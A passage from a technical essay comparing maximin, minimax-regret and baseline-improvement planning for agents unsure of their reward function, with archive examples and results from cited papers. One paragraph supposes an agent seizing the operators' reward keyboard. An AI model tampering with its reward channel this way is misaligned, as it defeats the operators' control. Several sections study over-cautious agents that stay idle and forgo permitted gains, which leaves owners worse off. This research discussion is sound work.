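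The same condition can be stated in terms of weightings of the candidates. Write conv(ℛ) for the set of all weighted averages of candidates. Allowing the adversary to pick an average changes nothing, since the return under an average can't be lower than the return under the worst candidate in it. For closed and bounded sets, the minimax theorem then gives

$$\max_{f\in F}\;\min_{r\in \mathrm{conv}(\mathcal{R})} r\cdot f\;=\;\min_{r\in \mathrm{conv}(\mathcal{R})}\;\max_{f\in F}\, r\cdot f$$

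On the right-hand side, the adversary chooses a weighting first, and the agent then chooses the best policy for it. If the common value is 0, no policy earns more than 0 under some weighting, so the status quo, which earns 0, is optimal under that weighting. Conversely, if the status quo is optimal under some weighting, every other policy averages 0 or less under it, so each of those policies earns 0 or less under at least one candidate. Keeping the status quo is therefore a maximin choice exactly when it is optimal under some weighting of the candidates.

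The weights can be arbitrarily lopsided. In the archive, doing nothing is optimal if the weight on preservation is at least six times the weight on order plus five times the weight on ease of finding. An agent maximising expected return would therefore stay idle only if it were at least 83% sure of the preservation reading. A maximin agent stays idle because such a weighting exists, whether or not it is plausible.

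These conclusions depend on scoring the status quo as 0 under every reward function, which is a choice, as the example of adding 9 to one column showed.

### Larger sets, and an adversary who can switch

Adding candidate reward functions can never make the agent more willing to leave the status quo, provided that the status quo scores 0 under the new ones too, because a policy that leaves it must then beat 0 under more reward functions. Without the preservation reading, the archive's agent would adopt the moderate plan, which guarantees 5. Adding that one reading lowers the best guaranteed return to 0 and stops the work. The designer may consider the reading very unlikely, but under this rule can use that judgement only when deciding whether to include it.

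The agent becomes even more cautious if the adversary may pick a new candidate reward function at every step. Suppose the agent can sort and index, one after the other. Under either reading the total reward is 2, so doing both tasks is better than staying idle. But an adversary who can switch uses the ease-of-finding reading while the agent sorts and the order reading while it indexes. Each step then loses 1, for a total of −2, so the agent stays idle even though no owner holds a view that makes both steps bad.

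Agents often plan this way because the standard planning method works backwards one step at a time, and the easiest way to make it cautious is to take the worst case at each step. Gadot and colleagues prove that this solves the problem for a larger set, in which each state can draw its rewards from a different candidate, and they call the resulting behaviour overly conservative. With two candidates that differ in each of ten states, the larger set contains 1,024 combinations. When only the rewards are uncertain, the linear program avoids this by keeping one candidate fixed throughout.

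### Lavaland

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) contains an early experiment on this kind of planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a designer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass, and who never considers lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. One agent took the designer's proxy reward literally, while the other inferred a sample of candidate reward functions from it and maximised the worst-case return across them. The sample included functions that penalised lava heavily, because nothing in training showed how the designer felt about it.

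The experiment had four versions. In the simplest, the agent had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. In another, two sensors had always matched during training, but in the test one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The two harder versions had no indicator for lava, and the agent received only 50 noisy numbers per cell. In one of these, the designer based the proxy directly on those numbers, and in the other, on the output of a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target.

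The outcome measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. The cautious agent reliably avoided lava in the two simple versions and did about as well with the raw numbers. The classifier version was much harder for both agents because the classifier sometimes labelled a lava cell as a target before planning began.

This is good evidence that a worst-case planner can avoid a danger its designer forgot. It is weaker evidence that the planner is useful, since a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly on this measure. The cautious robot does reach its target in the example routes. However, the experiment probably didn't test a version that defaults to standing still, because that reference point had performed worse in the team's internal comparison. The team also admitted that the agent avoids unfamiliar good things, "like a giant pot of gold", because gold and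 lava are indistinguishable under the worst sampled reward function. They proposed having the agent ask the designer.

### Later evidence on cautious planners

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, built an agent that questioned a simulated designer and planned cautiously in the meantime, on maps of 12 by 12 cells. One planner took the worst of 100 sampled rewards in each state, and another subtracted 100 times the variance of the sampled rewards from their average. In the example maps, both kept the robot near its starting cell, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". A milder planner, which subtracted the variance only once, gave the best balance of return and certainty among the four he tried. But it still gave up a lot of return while the agent was unsure of the reward function, and the loss vanished at about the time an incautious planner had also become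 optimal.

The same difficulty arises in offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of past data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two slot machines. The data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. The second could pay out anywhere from never to always. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty plays the first machine forever. As in the lower-bound result, it chooses the machine with the higher lower bound, about one half rather than zero, whatever the upper bounds are. An agent that averaged over the possibilities tried the second machine briefly and then settled on the better one. It did slightly worse than the cautious agent when the second machine was bad and much better when it was good. On 33 standard datasets, an algorithm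 that Ni and colleagues based on this averaging approach was competitive with the leading cautious methods, and it did best where the data came from poor behaviour.

In *UBP2* (2026), an agent learned its reward function from people's preferences between behaviours and then controlled a simulated robot arm. Penalising uncertain plans at test time lowered the success rate on all four tasks, from 86% to 51% on one and from 78% to 31% on another, because the uncertain plans were often the good ones. The cautious agent's results varied a lot between runs, though. Neither this penalty nor Liampas's variance penalty is strict maximin, but both make the agent more cautious, as maximin does.

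### Where worst-case planning makes sense

The robot hiding from sensors has a good reason to follow maximin. An opponent who wants to catch it, and who may know its habits, will place the sensors where they are worst for it, so the worst case is also likely. McMahan and colleagues give another example, a welding contest with three judges who care about speed, power consumption and precision. Any judge can eliminate a robot, so only its lowest score counts. An archive in which every owner has a veto would be similar. Ordinary uncertainty about rewards is different, because nobody chooses what the owners want in order to make the agent do badly.

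Another reason is that some harm is irreversible. If the ambitious plan destroys records, the owners can't get them back, but an agent that waits can usually reorganise the archive next month, after someone has asked what the owners meant. Maximin reflects this difference only as far as the returns do, so it treats a reversible loss of 8 the same as an irreversible one.

Maximin is also most useful when the agent has a safe option, one with a tolerable result under every candidate reward function, and its other options might be disastrous. When every action, including inaction, is terrible under some candidate, maximin selects the one whose worst case is slightly less terrible, regardless of how the actions compare otherwise.

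### Pessimism about unknown unknowns

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes the most careful case that worst-case planning can make an agent usefully cautious. Its agent is idealised, with unlimited computing power. The agent is uncertain about the whole environment, so each candidate it considers is a world-model that predicts both events and rewards. It assigns probabilities to these models and updates them as it observes more. At each step it selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β, and then maximises the worst expected return among them. With β = 0.95, it ignores only the least likely models, whose combined probability is under 5%.

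The agent also has a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. It hands a decision to the mentor when its own worst-case value is 0, or when the mentor would do considerably better under a randomly drawn guess about the world and the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of handing over a decision falls to zero.

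Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Take any event E that is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here w(μ) is the initial probability of the true world-model μ, and c_E is the initial probability of a second model, μ_E, divided by w(μ). The model μ_E makes the same predictions as μ until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever after.

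The proof relies on the two models making identical predictions until E happens. Observations before then cannot change the ratio of their probabilities, so μ_E stays among the models the agent considers if β is close enough to 1. Under μ_E, an action that causes E has a value of zero, so the agent picks an action with a positive worst-case value, or asks the mentor if there is none.

In effect, every new event has its own preservation reading. The designer of the archive had to write that reading down, but a rich enough class of models automatically contains one for each event, so the agent can avoid catastrophes that nobody has described to it. The same argument applies to wonderful events, because the proof doesn't assume that E is bad. An agent this pessimistic would therefore leave the pot of gold alone unless the mentor picked it up first.

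In the archive, an agent with no attractive option does nothing, but this agent asks the mentor for help, learns from what the mentor does, and can then act alone in similar situations. It can also improve on the mentor's choices. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions with rewards of 1 and ½. However high β is, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. Both actions have precedents, so pessimism doesn't stop the agent from learning which has the higher reward.

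They also offer an informal argument about unknown rewards, which they stress is not a proof. Suppose operators reward the agent by typing a number on a keyboard. In one model, reward is whatever number gets typed, and in another, it is how satisfied the operators are. An agent that maximised expected return might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that takes both models seriously would not, because the plan has a low value under the second.

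The guarantee applies to an agent that can run only with very simple classes of models, and the performance results hold only in the long run. The guarantee may also require a β very close to 1. If c_E w(μ) is 0.001, even β = 0.9999 leaves up to a 10% chance that the agent causes the event. A long initial period in which the mentor makes every decision would help by raising the probability of the true model. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge Gaskett's 2003 finding that extreme pessimism did more harm than good in experiments with simpler agents.

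### Worse than the current routine

An agent that plans for the worst case can do worse than current practice. In the archive example, maximin has the agent do nothing. If the owners want order, doing nothing returns 0 and the current routine returns 3, so maximin leaves them 3 worse off than the routine would. If they want things to be easy to find, they are 1 worse off. They gain only under the preservation reading, by 3.

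Maximin guarantees a return of 0 but doesn't compare that with what the owners already have. The moderate plan would beat the routine by at least 2 under every reading, but the agent rejects it because it could return −1, even though the routine would return −3 in the same case. Cohen and Hutter's agent does match its mentor in the long run, but that is because they had to add a provision to the worst-case rule that lets the agent hand decisions to the mentor.

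## Minimising the worst-case regret

Under maximin, the archive's agent gave up even the modest benefits of the current routine, because the preservation reading alone determined its choice. An agent that minimises its worst-case regret instead compares each policy's return with the best return available under the same reading. The difference is the policy's regret under that reading. The best available returns are 10 for order, 5 for ease of finding and 0 for preservation.

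| Policy | Order | Ease of finding | Preservation | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Current routine | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Moderate plan | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Ambitious plan | 0 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

The agent picks the moderate plan. It now ranks doing nothing last, because an idle agent misses the whole benefit of the ambitious plan if the owners want order.

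The agent can lower its worst-case regret further by randomising between two plans. If it adopts the moderate plan with probability p and the ambitious plan otherwise, its expected regret is 4p under order and 8 − 7p under preservation. These are equal at p = 8/11, where each is 32/11, or about 2.9. No other mixture has a lower worst-case regret. If regret is weighted by 7/11 under order and 4/11 under preservation, the moderate and ambitious plans both average 32/11 and the other two policies average more, so any mixture has an expected regret of at least 32/11 in one of the two cases.

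Mixing doesn't make the agent safer, though. The 32/11 is an average over the agent's random draw. Owners who care about preservation face a 3/11 chance of getting the ambitious plan and losing 8, which lowers their expected return from −1 to −2.9.

Minimising worst-case regret also doesn't limit how low the return can fall. Suppose the ambitious plan returned 15 for order instead of 10. The moderate plan's worst regret would rise to 9 while the ambitious plan's stayed at 8, so an agent that had to pick one plan would switch to the ambitious one, even though it would damage preservation as much as before. A big enough possible gain under one reading can outweigh any fixed loss under another. A designer who needs a minimum return has to add it as a separate constraint. In defence of the rule, Regan and Boutilier point out that a policy has regret under a reward function only if some other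 policy does better under it. If every policy does terribly under one candidate, the agent can't avoid that result by choosing differently.

### An adversary with a rival policy

Regan and Boutilier describe minimax regret as a game between the agent and an adversary. The agent chooses a policy f, the adversary then chooses a reward function r and a policy g, and the agent loses r·g − r·f. For any r, the adversary maximises this loss by choosing as g the best policy for r, so the loss equals the regret of f under r. Under maximin, the adversary chooses only r.

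Upper bounds matter for regret because it compares the agent's policy with a rival policy. If each reward has its own lower and upper bound, the adversary sets a reward to its upper bound wherever g visits more often than f, and to its lower bound wherever f visits more often. In the example from the discussion of maximin, one action earns exactly 2.1 and the other earns between 2 and 5. A maximin agent always takes the first. But the first action could have a regret of 2.9 and the second at most 0.1, so an agent that minimises worst-case regret, and may randomise, takes the second about 97% of the time.

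Minimising the worst-case regret makes the agent more willing to try things, but also more exposed to careless upper bounds. If an expert wrote that the second action could earn from −50 to 5,000, the agent would take it 99% of the time. Errors in either bound can mislead this agent, whereas a maximin agent is vulnerable to lower bounds that are too low.

### Options that nobody should take

The adversary picks the rival from the policies available to the agent, so a longer list of policies can change the agent's choice. Suppose somebody adds a reckless plan to the archive that returns 20 for order and −20 under each of the other readings. The best return for order is now 20, and the worst regrets become:

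| Policy | Worst regret before | Worst regret now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 10 | 20 |
| Current routine | 7 | 17 |
| Moderate plan | 4 | 14 |
| Ambitious plan | 8 | 10 |
| Reckless plan | – | 25 |

If the agent must pick one plan, adding the reckless plan makes it switch from the moderate plan to the ambitious one. It switches even though the other four plans are unchanged and it never takes the reckless plan, which has the highest worst-case regret. Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret on these grounds in the 1950s. The switch also violates Milnor's condition that adding a row must not reverse the ranking of two existing rows.

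Allowing the agent to randomise makes it less cautious. The mixture with the lowest worst-case regret gives the moderate plan a probability of 10/22, the ambitious plan 5/22 and the reckless plan 7/22, so the agent takes the reckless plan nearly a third of the time. The mixture's worst-case regret is about 8.6, lower than that of any single plan, but its expected return under preservation is about −8.6.

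The problem is larger in a Markov decision process than in a table with five rows. The options are all the policies the agent could follow, and giving the agent one new action adds many policies at once. Some of them may do very well under one candidate reward function and very badly under the rest.

Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, separate two lists (which they call menus) that the usual definition treats as one: the options the agent can choose and the options against which it measures regret. This suggests repairing the rule by measuring regret only against policies that a sensible person would consider. If the comparison list contains just the four original policies, an agent that must pick one plan goes back to the moderate plan, even when the reckless plan is available. The designer then has to defend the comparison list. If the list contains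 only the current routine, regret is minus the improvement over the routine, so maximising the worst-case improvement is the same as minimising the worst-case regret against that one policy.

### Changing course without learning anything

Menu dependence can also make an agent change its mind. Suppose the reckless plan must start today, while the other plans can start tomorrow without losing any value. Today the agent has five policies to compare, so it decides to wait and start the ambitious plan tomorrow. If it recalculates tomorrow, when the reckless plan is no longer available, it compares only four policies and starts the moderate plan instead, although it has learnt nothing overnight.

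Halpern and Leung explain procrastination similarly, using the example of a student who keeps planning to study tomorrow. They prove that an agent won't reverse its preferences like this if it keeps forgone opportunities in the comparison list and receives no new information. In the archive, the agent would then stick to the ambitious plan because of a reckless option that it never wanted and can no longer take. This is consistent, but I doubt many owners would find it more sensible than reversing.

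When the agent receives new information, keeping forgone opportunities in the list is still necessary to prevent reversals but no longer sufficient. Halpern and Leung give an extra condition on the agent's beliefs that, together with this, does prevent them. Lim and Park instead derive a dynamically consistent form of minimax regret from axioms. According to *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Epstein and Le Breton showed that the same difficulty affects essentially every rule that doesn't maximise expected utility. An agent avoids the problem if it commits to one policy at the start and follows it, but not if it replans each time the owners answer a question.

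### Finding the policy

If the list of candidate reward functions is finite, the calculation is easy. The agent first solves an ordinary planning problem for each candidate rᵢ to find its best return Vᵢ. It then solves one linear program, minimising δ subject to Vᵢ − rᵢ·f ≤ δ for every i.

A whole region of reward functions is harder to handle. For a fixed policy f, the adversary maximises the regret V(r) − r·f, where V(r) is the best return under r. V is the maximum of many linear functions, so it is convex, and so is the regret. A convex function reaches its maximum over a flat-sided region at a corner, and a region defined by fifty separate intervals has 2⁵⁰ corners, more than a quadrillion. Maximin avoids this difficulty because its adversary only minimises r·f, which is linear in r.

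Regan and Boutilier avoid listing the corners by building up the adversary's options as needed:

1. The **master problem** is a linear program in which the adversary may use only a short list of pairs, each made up of a reward function and its best policy. Its value can't exceed the true minimax regret, because the adversary has fewer options than it should.
2. The **subproblem** takes the policy f from the master problem and finds its worst regret over the whole region. This can't be lower than the true minimax regret.
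3. If the two values agree, f is optimal. If they don't, the pair that the subproblem found corresponds to the most violated constraint. The method adds it to the list and solves the master problem again.

The method starts with only the order reading in the archive, and the master problem gives the ambitious plan, with a regret of 0. The subproblem finds that this plan has a regret of 8 under the preservation reading, so the method adds that reading. The master problem then returns the 8/11 and 3/11 mixture, with a regret of 32/11. The subproblem finds no reading with a higher regret, so the method stops without adding the ease-of-finding reading.

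In the tests, the gap between the two values shrank quickly in the early rounds, so a user can stop early with a good policy and a known margin of error.

### Why planning backwards fails

As with maximin, planning backwards one step at a time (dynamic programming) would let the adversary switch reward functions between steps. In the earlier example, the agent sorts and then indexes. If it could choose either task at each step, its regret for doing this would be 4 under either reading, because it earns 2 and would have earned 6 by doing the better task twice. If the adversary could switch between steps, the regret would rise to 8.

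Regan and Boutilier therefore enforce one choice of reward function throughout. In their subproblem, a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair records whether the rival policy takes that action in that state. Programs with many such variables can be very slow to solve, so a faster version, the linear relaxation, lets the variables take fractional values. The resulting value function may not match any real policy. But the reward function still belongs to the candidate set, so the method can compute the best policy for that reward function and add a valid constraint.

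The relaxation's average error in minimax regret was well under 10% on random problems. But it can miss the worst reward function, and then the regret it computes is too low. A designer who wants a guarantee needs to run the exact calculation at least once, to check the final policy.

*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) adapts dynamic programming to regret when the uncertainties at different states are independent. For dependent uncertainties, the method plans over several steps at a time, which takes more computation but captures more of the dependence. A later corrigendum describes an error in the original paper, so the paper's claim to an exact solution should be read with caution.

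### Hardness, and a short cut

Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing the minimax-regret policy for a region of reward functions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. They also found that the adversary's rival policy is always optimal for some candidate reward function, so the agent can ignore all other rivals. Policies that are optimal for some candidate are called nondominated. The archive's current routine isn't one of them, because the moderate plan beats it under every reading.

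For a fixed rival g, finding the worst reward function is a linear program, and the prices from the maximin calculation work here too. With the candidate set written as Cr ≤ d, the agent solves

$$\min_{f,\,\delta,\,y}\;\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad d\cdot y_g\le\delta,\quad C^{\top}y_g=g-f,\quad y_g\ge 0\quad\text{for every nondominated } g$$

where f must again be an achievable set of visitation frequencies. The maximin program had −f where this one has g − f, and it needed one set of prices instead of one for each rival.

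Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, combined this idea with their master problem. On very small random problems, the new method took roughly a tenth as long as the old one if the nondominated policies had already been listed.

The list of nondominated policies can be long. In one set of tests with 64 states, the average number grew from 2 to 6,116 as the number of independent reward parameters rose from two to eight, and the time to list them grew from about a second to more than 21 hours. The number of states mattered much less. With two reward attributes, going from 4 to 64 states raised the average only from about 3 to 11. A large archive with a few open questions about the owners' wishes may therefore be easier to plan for than a small one with many. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*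 later reduced the listing time by orders of magnitude, but that time still grows in proportion to the number of policies.

A partial list of policies is often enough. If, for every candidate reward function, the list includes a policy within ε of the best one, the chosen policy's worst-case regret is at most 2ε above the minimum. With 256 states and six reward parameters, Regan and Boutilier needed only 500 policies to bring the relative error in minimax regret below 2%. Listing them took under two hours, and each regret calculation then took less than half a second. In a follow-up, they dropped policies that a user's answers had ruled out, which kept the list short and made room for more relevant ones.

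Uncertain dynamics make the problem harder. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) proves that just checking the worst regret of a given policy is then hard, even if the uncertainty at each state-action pair is independent of the rest. Minimising worst-case regret over a finite list of reward functions needs only a linear program, but *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* proves that doing so over a finite list of whole MDPs is NP-hard if the policy must be deterministic.

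### The comparison with maximin

In the founding experiment on regret with uncertain rewards, Regan and Boutilier compared minimax regret with maximin while a simulated user answered questions. For the twenty random problems mentioned earlier, they drew a true reward for each of the 50 state-action pairs but gave the agent only an interval for each. After every answer, the agent recomputed its policy under one of the two rules.

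One of two strategies chose the next question. The first halved the widest remaining interval. The second, called the current-solution strategy, multiplied each interval's width by how often the agent's policy or the rival policy visited that pair, whichever was higher, and asked about the interval with the largest product. Maximin has no rival policy, so under that rule only the agent's visits counted. This gave four combinations of rule and strategy. Regan and Boutilier measured each policy's guaranteed return, its worst regret and its true regret, which is the return it lost under the true reward function.

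Minimax regret combined with current-solution questions did extremely well on all three measures. After the first few questions, it had a higher guaranteed return than either maximin combination, although guaranteed return is what maximin maximises. The regret-based agent must have asked better questions and so had a better candidate set, because no policy can guarantee more than the maximin policy on the same candidate set.

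Comparing the two agents that halved the widest interval would show the effect of the rule alone, because they asked the same questions and so always had the same candidate set. Regan and Boutilier found a wide gap in true regret overall but give no separate number for this pair.

The experiment's design also favoured minimax regret. Each reward had its own interval, so the maximin agent ignored every upper bound. The true rewards were random, not the worst possible, and the problems had no safe default action. The experiment is therefore good evidence that maximin gives up a lot of return in ordinary cases, but weak evidence about rare disasters, which are the main reason to use maximin.

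The current-solution strategy reduced regret faster than halving the widest interval did, even though it left 68% of the intervals' total width and halving left only 15.6%. It asked nothing about most pairs and up to eight questions about a few important ones. It found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, but needed more to prove that the policy was good.

In the second test, the server problem with 90 states and ten actions, both worst-case and true regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, fewer than one for every four unknown rewards. The regret-based agent asked questions about 12% of the state-action pairs, while the maximin agent using the same strategy asked questions about 68%. One likely reason is that the regret-based agent can use the rival policy to see which alternatives might still be better, and a maximin agent has no rival policy.

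### Unsolvable mazes

Regret is also used in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by practising in simulated environments. The uncertain set there usually contains levels, such as different mazes, rather than reward functions. The adversary is a program that builds levels for the agent to practise on.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) compares three ways of building mazes. The first placed walls at random. The second used an adversary that tried to minimise the agent's return, as in maximin, and learnt to build mazes with unreachable goals. The third used an adversary that maximised regret. An unsolvable maze has zero regret because even the best possible policy fails, so this adversary gains nothing by building one.

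The best possible score in a new maze is usually unknown. The PAIRED method therefore trains a second agent, the antagonist, in the same mazes. It estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the first agent's average score. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the first agent learns to reduce it. If the first agent can't yet solve simple mazes, those are the ones that produce regret, and the mazes become harder as it improves.

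Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on mazes that people had designed, with ten attempts for each of five training runs:

| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random walls | 0% | 0% |
| Worst-case adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |

The same pattern appeared with a simulated hopping robot. A full-strength worst-case adversary pushed so hard on the joints that the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there, while the regret-based adversary kept the task feasible.

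An unsolvable maze resembles the archive's preservation reading. No policy can do well in either case, and a maximin agent bases its choice entirely on that case. But part of the gap in the table comes from differences in learning rather than from cautious choice among known options. The worst-case agent did badly on the test mazes mainly because it had hardly any solvable ones to practise on.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and every outcome is clearly a success or a failure. "Clearly" here means that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the differences within either group. Failing where success was possible gives a regret of at least that gap, whereas a policy that succeeds wherever possible always has a smaller regret. The result doesn't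 apply to the archive, because its returns don't split into two clear groups.

### When a mouse learns the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used regret against a different failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In one of the paper's environments, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese, which is almost always in the top-left corner during training. The mouse may learn to go to the corner and run past the cheese when somebody moves it.

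A mouse trained to maximise its average return has little reason to learn to follow the cheese rather than go to the corner if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough. Suppose training only guarantees an average return within some tolerance of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a corner-seeking policy can meet this standard if the share of such mazes is no larger than the tolerance. A regret-maximising adversary would keep presenting these mazes until the mouse learnt to follow the cheese. The researchers also prove that any policy within ε of the minimax regret comes within ε of the best return under every mixture of mazes.

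In their experiments, a mouse trained on randomly drawn mazes reliably learnt the right goal only once about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at even lower shares. In a version where the misleading cue was a dish, training on random mazes also worked at 1%. The most flexible regret-based method, when given the exact best score for each maze, succeeded at every positive share they tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

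The flexible method depended on knowing the exact best score. In a harder environment, the mouse had to collect keys and open chests, and the risk was that it would learn to hoard keys. The method did worse than random training there when it had to estimate the best score from past attempts. High scores were rare in the important levels, so it underestimated the regret in those levels and didn't choose them often enough.

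These results are stronger evidence for choosing minimax regret over averaging than for choosing it over maximin, and they don't transfer directly to uncertain rewards. The mouse can see where the cheese is, so one policy can be optimal in every maze and the minimax regret is zero. The archive's agent can't see which reading is true, so its worst-case regret is at least 32/11. The experiments also assume that the reward function is right in the rare mazes. If the designer had written "reach the corner" by mistake, maximising regret would have taught the mouse that goal more thoroughly.

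### Ties at the worst case

Once an agent has reached the minimax regret, the rule gives it no reason to improve in environments where its regret is lower. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look the same to the agent but have the goal on opposite sides. The agent receives 1 for the right turn and −1 for the wrong one. It can do no better than guess, so its expected return is 0 and its regret is 1. Ordinary mazes give 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so regret in them never exceeds 0.9. A regret-maximising adversary therefore keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones even though it satisfies minimax regret.

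The refinement fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the worst levels, then minimises the worst regret over the remaining levels. It repeats this until no levels are left. The agent keeps its original guarantee, and its worst regret elsewhere cannot rise. Where some regret was unavoidable, an algorithm based on this idea significantly outperformed standard regret-based training.

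This refinement doesn't help when only the rewards are uncertain. The agent sees the same situations whichever reward function is true, so the first step already determines what it does in all of them.

Ties can still occur there. Suppose the archive's agent could follow the moderate plan but build a poorer index, with returns of 6, 3 and −1. This policy's regrets are 4, 2 and 1, so its worst-case regret ties with that of the full moderate plan, even though the full plan is better under ease of finding and equal otherwise. A designer can break such ties without changing the worst-case guarantee, either by comparing the second-worst regrets or by choosing the tied policy with the best average.

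### Weights and spare policies

Halpern and Leung also study a version of regret that falls between the worst case and the average. Their agent starts with a set of probability distributions, gives each a weight between 0 and 1, and multiplies the expected regret under each distribution by its weight. Each of the archive's readings can serve as one of these distributions. Giving preservation a weight of 0.1 reduces the ambitious plan's regret under that reading from 8 to 0.8. An agent that must pick one plan then chooses the ambitious one, just as it did when the preservation column was divided by ten.

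Someone has to choose the initial weights, but evidence can then change them. Distributions that made an observation likely gain weight relative to those that made it unlikely. This is useful when people's answers are unreliable. One mistaken answer can permanently remove the true reward function from the candidate set in Regan and Boutilier's method, but only makes it count for less in a weighted method.

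Sometimes the agent can also delay its choice. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* considers cases where the uncertainty ends shortly before the work begins, but training or approval limits how many policies people can prepare. In every test problem, adding a second policy reduced worst-case regret more than any later addition did, often to nearly zero. Engelen and colleagues give a simple example of a machine whose slip is unknown. The best single setting has a worst-case regret of 1/4, and three well-chosen settings reduce it to 1/16 if the operator can find out which one fits.

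In the archive, the best pair of plans is the moderate and the ambitious. If the owners say which reading is right before the work starts, the agent uses the ambitious plan if that reading is order and the moderate plan otherwise, and its worst-case regret falls from 4 to 1.

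## Guaranteeing improvement over a baseline policy

Minimax regret compares the agent with the best policy for each candidate reward function, which may be a policy nobody has tried. Owners who already have a working arrangement may want the more modest guarantee that the agent won't leave them worse off than that arrangement would have, whatever they turn out to value. An agent that maximises its worst-case improvement over this baseline can provide that guarantee, as long as the true reward function is in the candidate set. The agent can always follow the baseline itself, so its best worst-case improvement is never negative, and the policy it chooses returns at least as much as the baseline.

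### Two baselines for the archive

Doing nothing returns 0 under all three readings of the owners' instructions. With that as the baseline, a plan's improvement is simply its return, so the agent follows maximin and does nothing. With the current routine as the baseline, the improvements are:

| Policy | Order | Ease of finding | Preservation | Worst improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | −3 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
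| Current routine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate plan | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ambitious plan | 7 | 1 | −5 | −5 |

The agent picks the moderate plan, which guarantees a gain of 2. It can guarantee slightly more by doing nothing one time in seven and following the moderate plan otherwise. Doing nothing is worse than the routine under two of the readings, but it helps here because it beats the routine by 3 under preservation, where the moderate plan gains least. The mixture gains 15/7, or about 2.1, under both order and preservation, and more under ease of finding.

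If the owners had named the ambitious plan as the baseline, the agent would have kept it, because every other policy does worse under the order reading. It would also have kept the moderate plan if that were the baseline, because that plan is the best one for ease of finding. In general, the agent can guarantee an improvement only if some policy, possibly a randomised one, beats the baseline under every candidate reward function. Maximin has the same condition for leaving the status quo, except that here rewards are measured relative to the baseline. So keeping the baseline is an optimal choice whenever it is the best policy under some weighting of the candidates, however uneven.

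Adding a single reading can therefore stop all improvement. Suppose the owners might above all want things to stay where people remember them, and that under this reading the routine returns 2 and every other policy returns 0. The agent then keeps running the routine and gives up gains of at least 2 under the other three readings.

### A linear program with a single rival

When the agent knows the dynamics, this rule is about as easy to compute as maximin. For a finite list of candidates, the agent maximises z subject to z ≤ rᵢ·(f − f_b) for every i. For a flat-sided region Cr ≤ d, the adversary minimises r·(f − f_b) instead of r·f, so the prices y must satisfy Cᵀy = f_b − f. The program is then

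$$\max_{f\in F,\;y\ge 0}\;-\,d\cdot y\quad\text{subject to}\quad C^{\top}y+f=f_b$$

This program replaces the 0 on the right of the maximin program with f_b. Setting f = f_b and y = 0 satisfies the constraint and gives a value of 0, so the program can't return anything worse than the baseline. It is also the minimax-regret program with the baseline as the only comparison policy, so the agent doesn't have to list thousands of nondominated policies. The agent needs the baseline's visitation frequencies, but it can estimate them by observing the baseline's behavior, without knowing the reasons for it.

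With separate bounds on each reward, the adversary uses the lower bound wherever the agent visits more often than the baseline, and the upper bound wherever it visits less often. In the earlier example, one action earns exactly 2.1 and the other earns between 2 and 5. Switching from the first to the second could lose 0.1, and switching from the second to the first could lose 2.9, so the agent keeps whichever action is its baseline. Under maximin, the agent always took the first action, and under minimax regret it mostly took the second, regardless of the baseline.

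### Both policies under the same model

The guarantee depends on evaluating the agent and the baseline under the same candidate reward function. A common and more cautious test requires the new policy's worst return to be higher than the baseline's best. In the archive, the moderate plan returns between −1 and 6 and the routine between −3 and 3. The moderate plan fails this test because −1 is less than 3, even though it beats the routine under every candidate. The routine would also fail if tested against itself, because its worst return is lower than its best.

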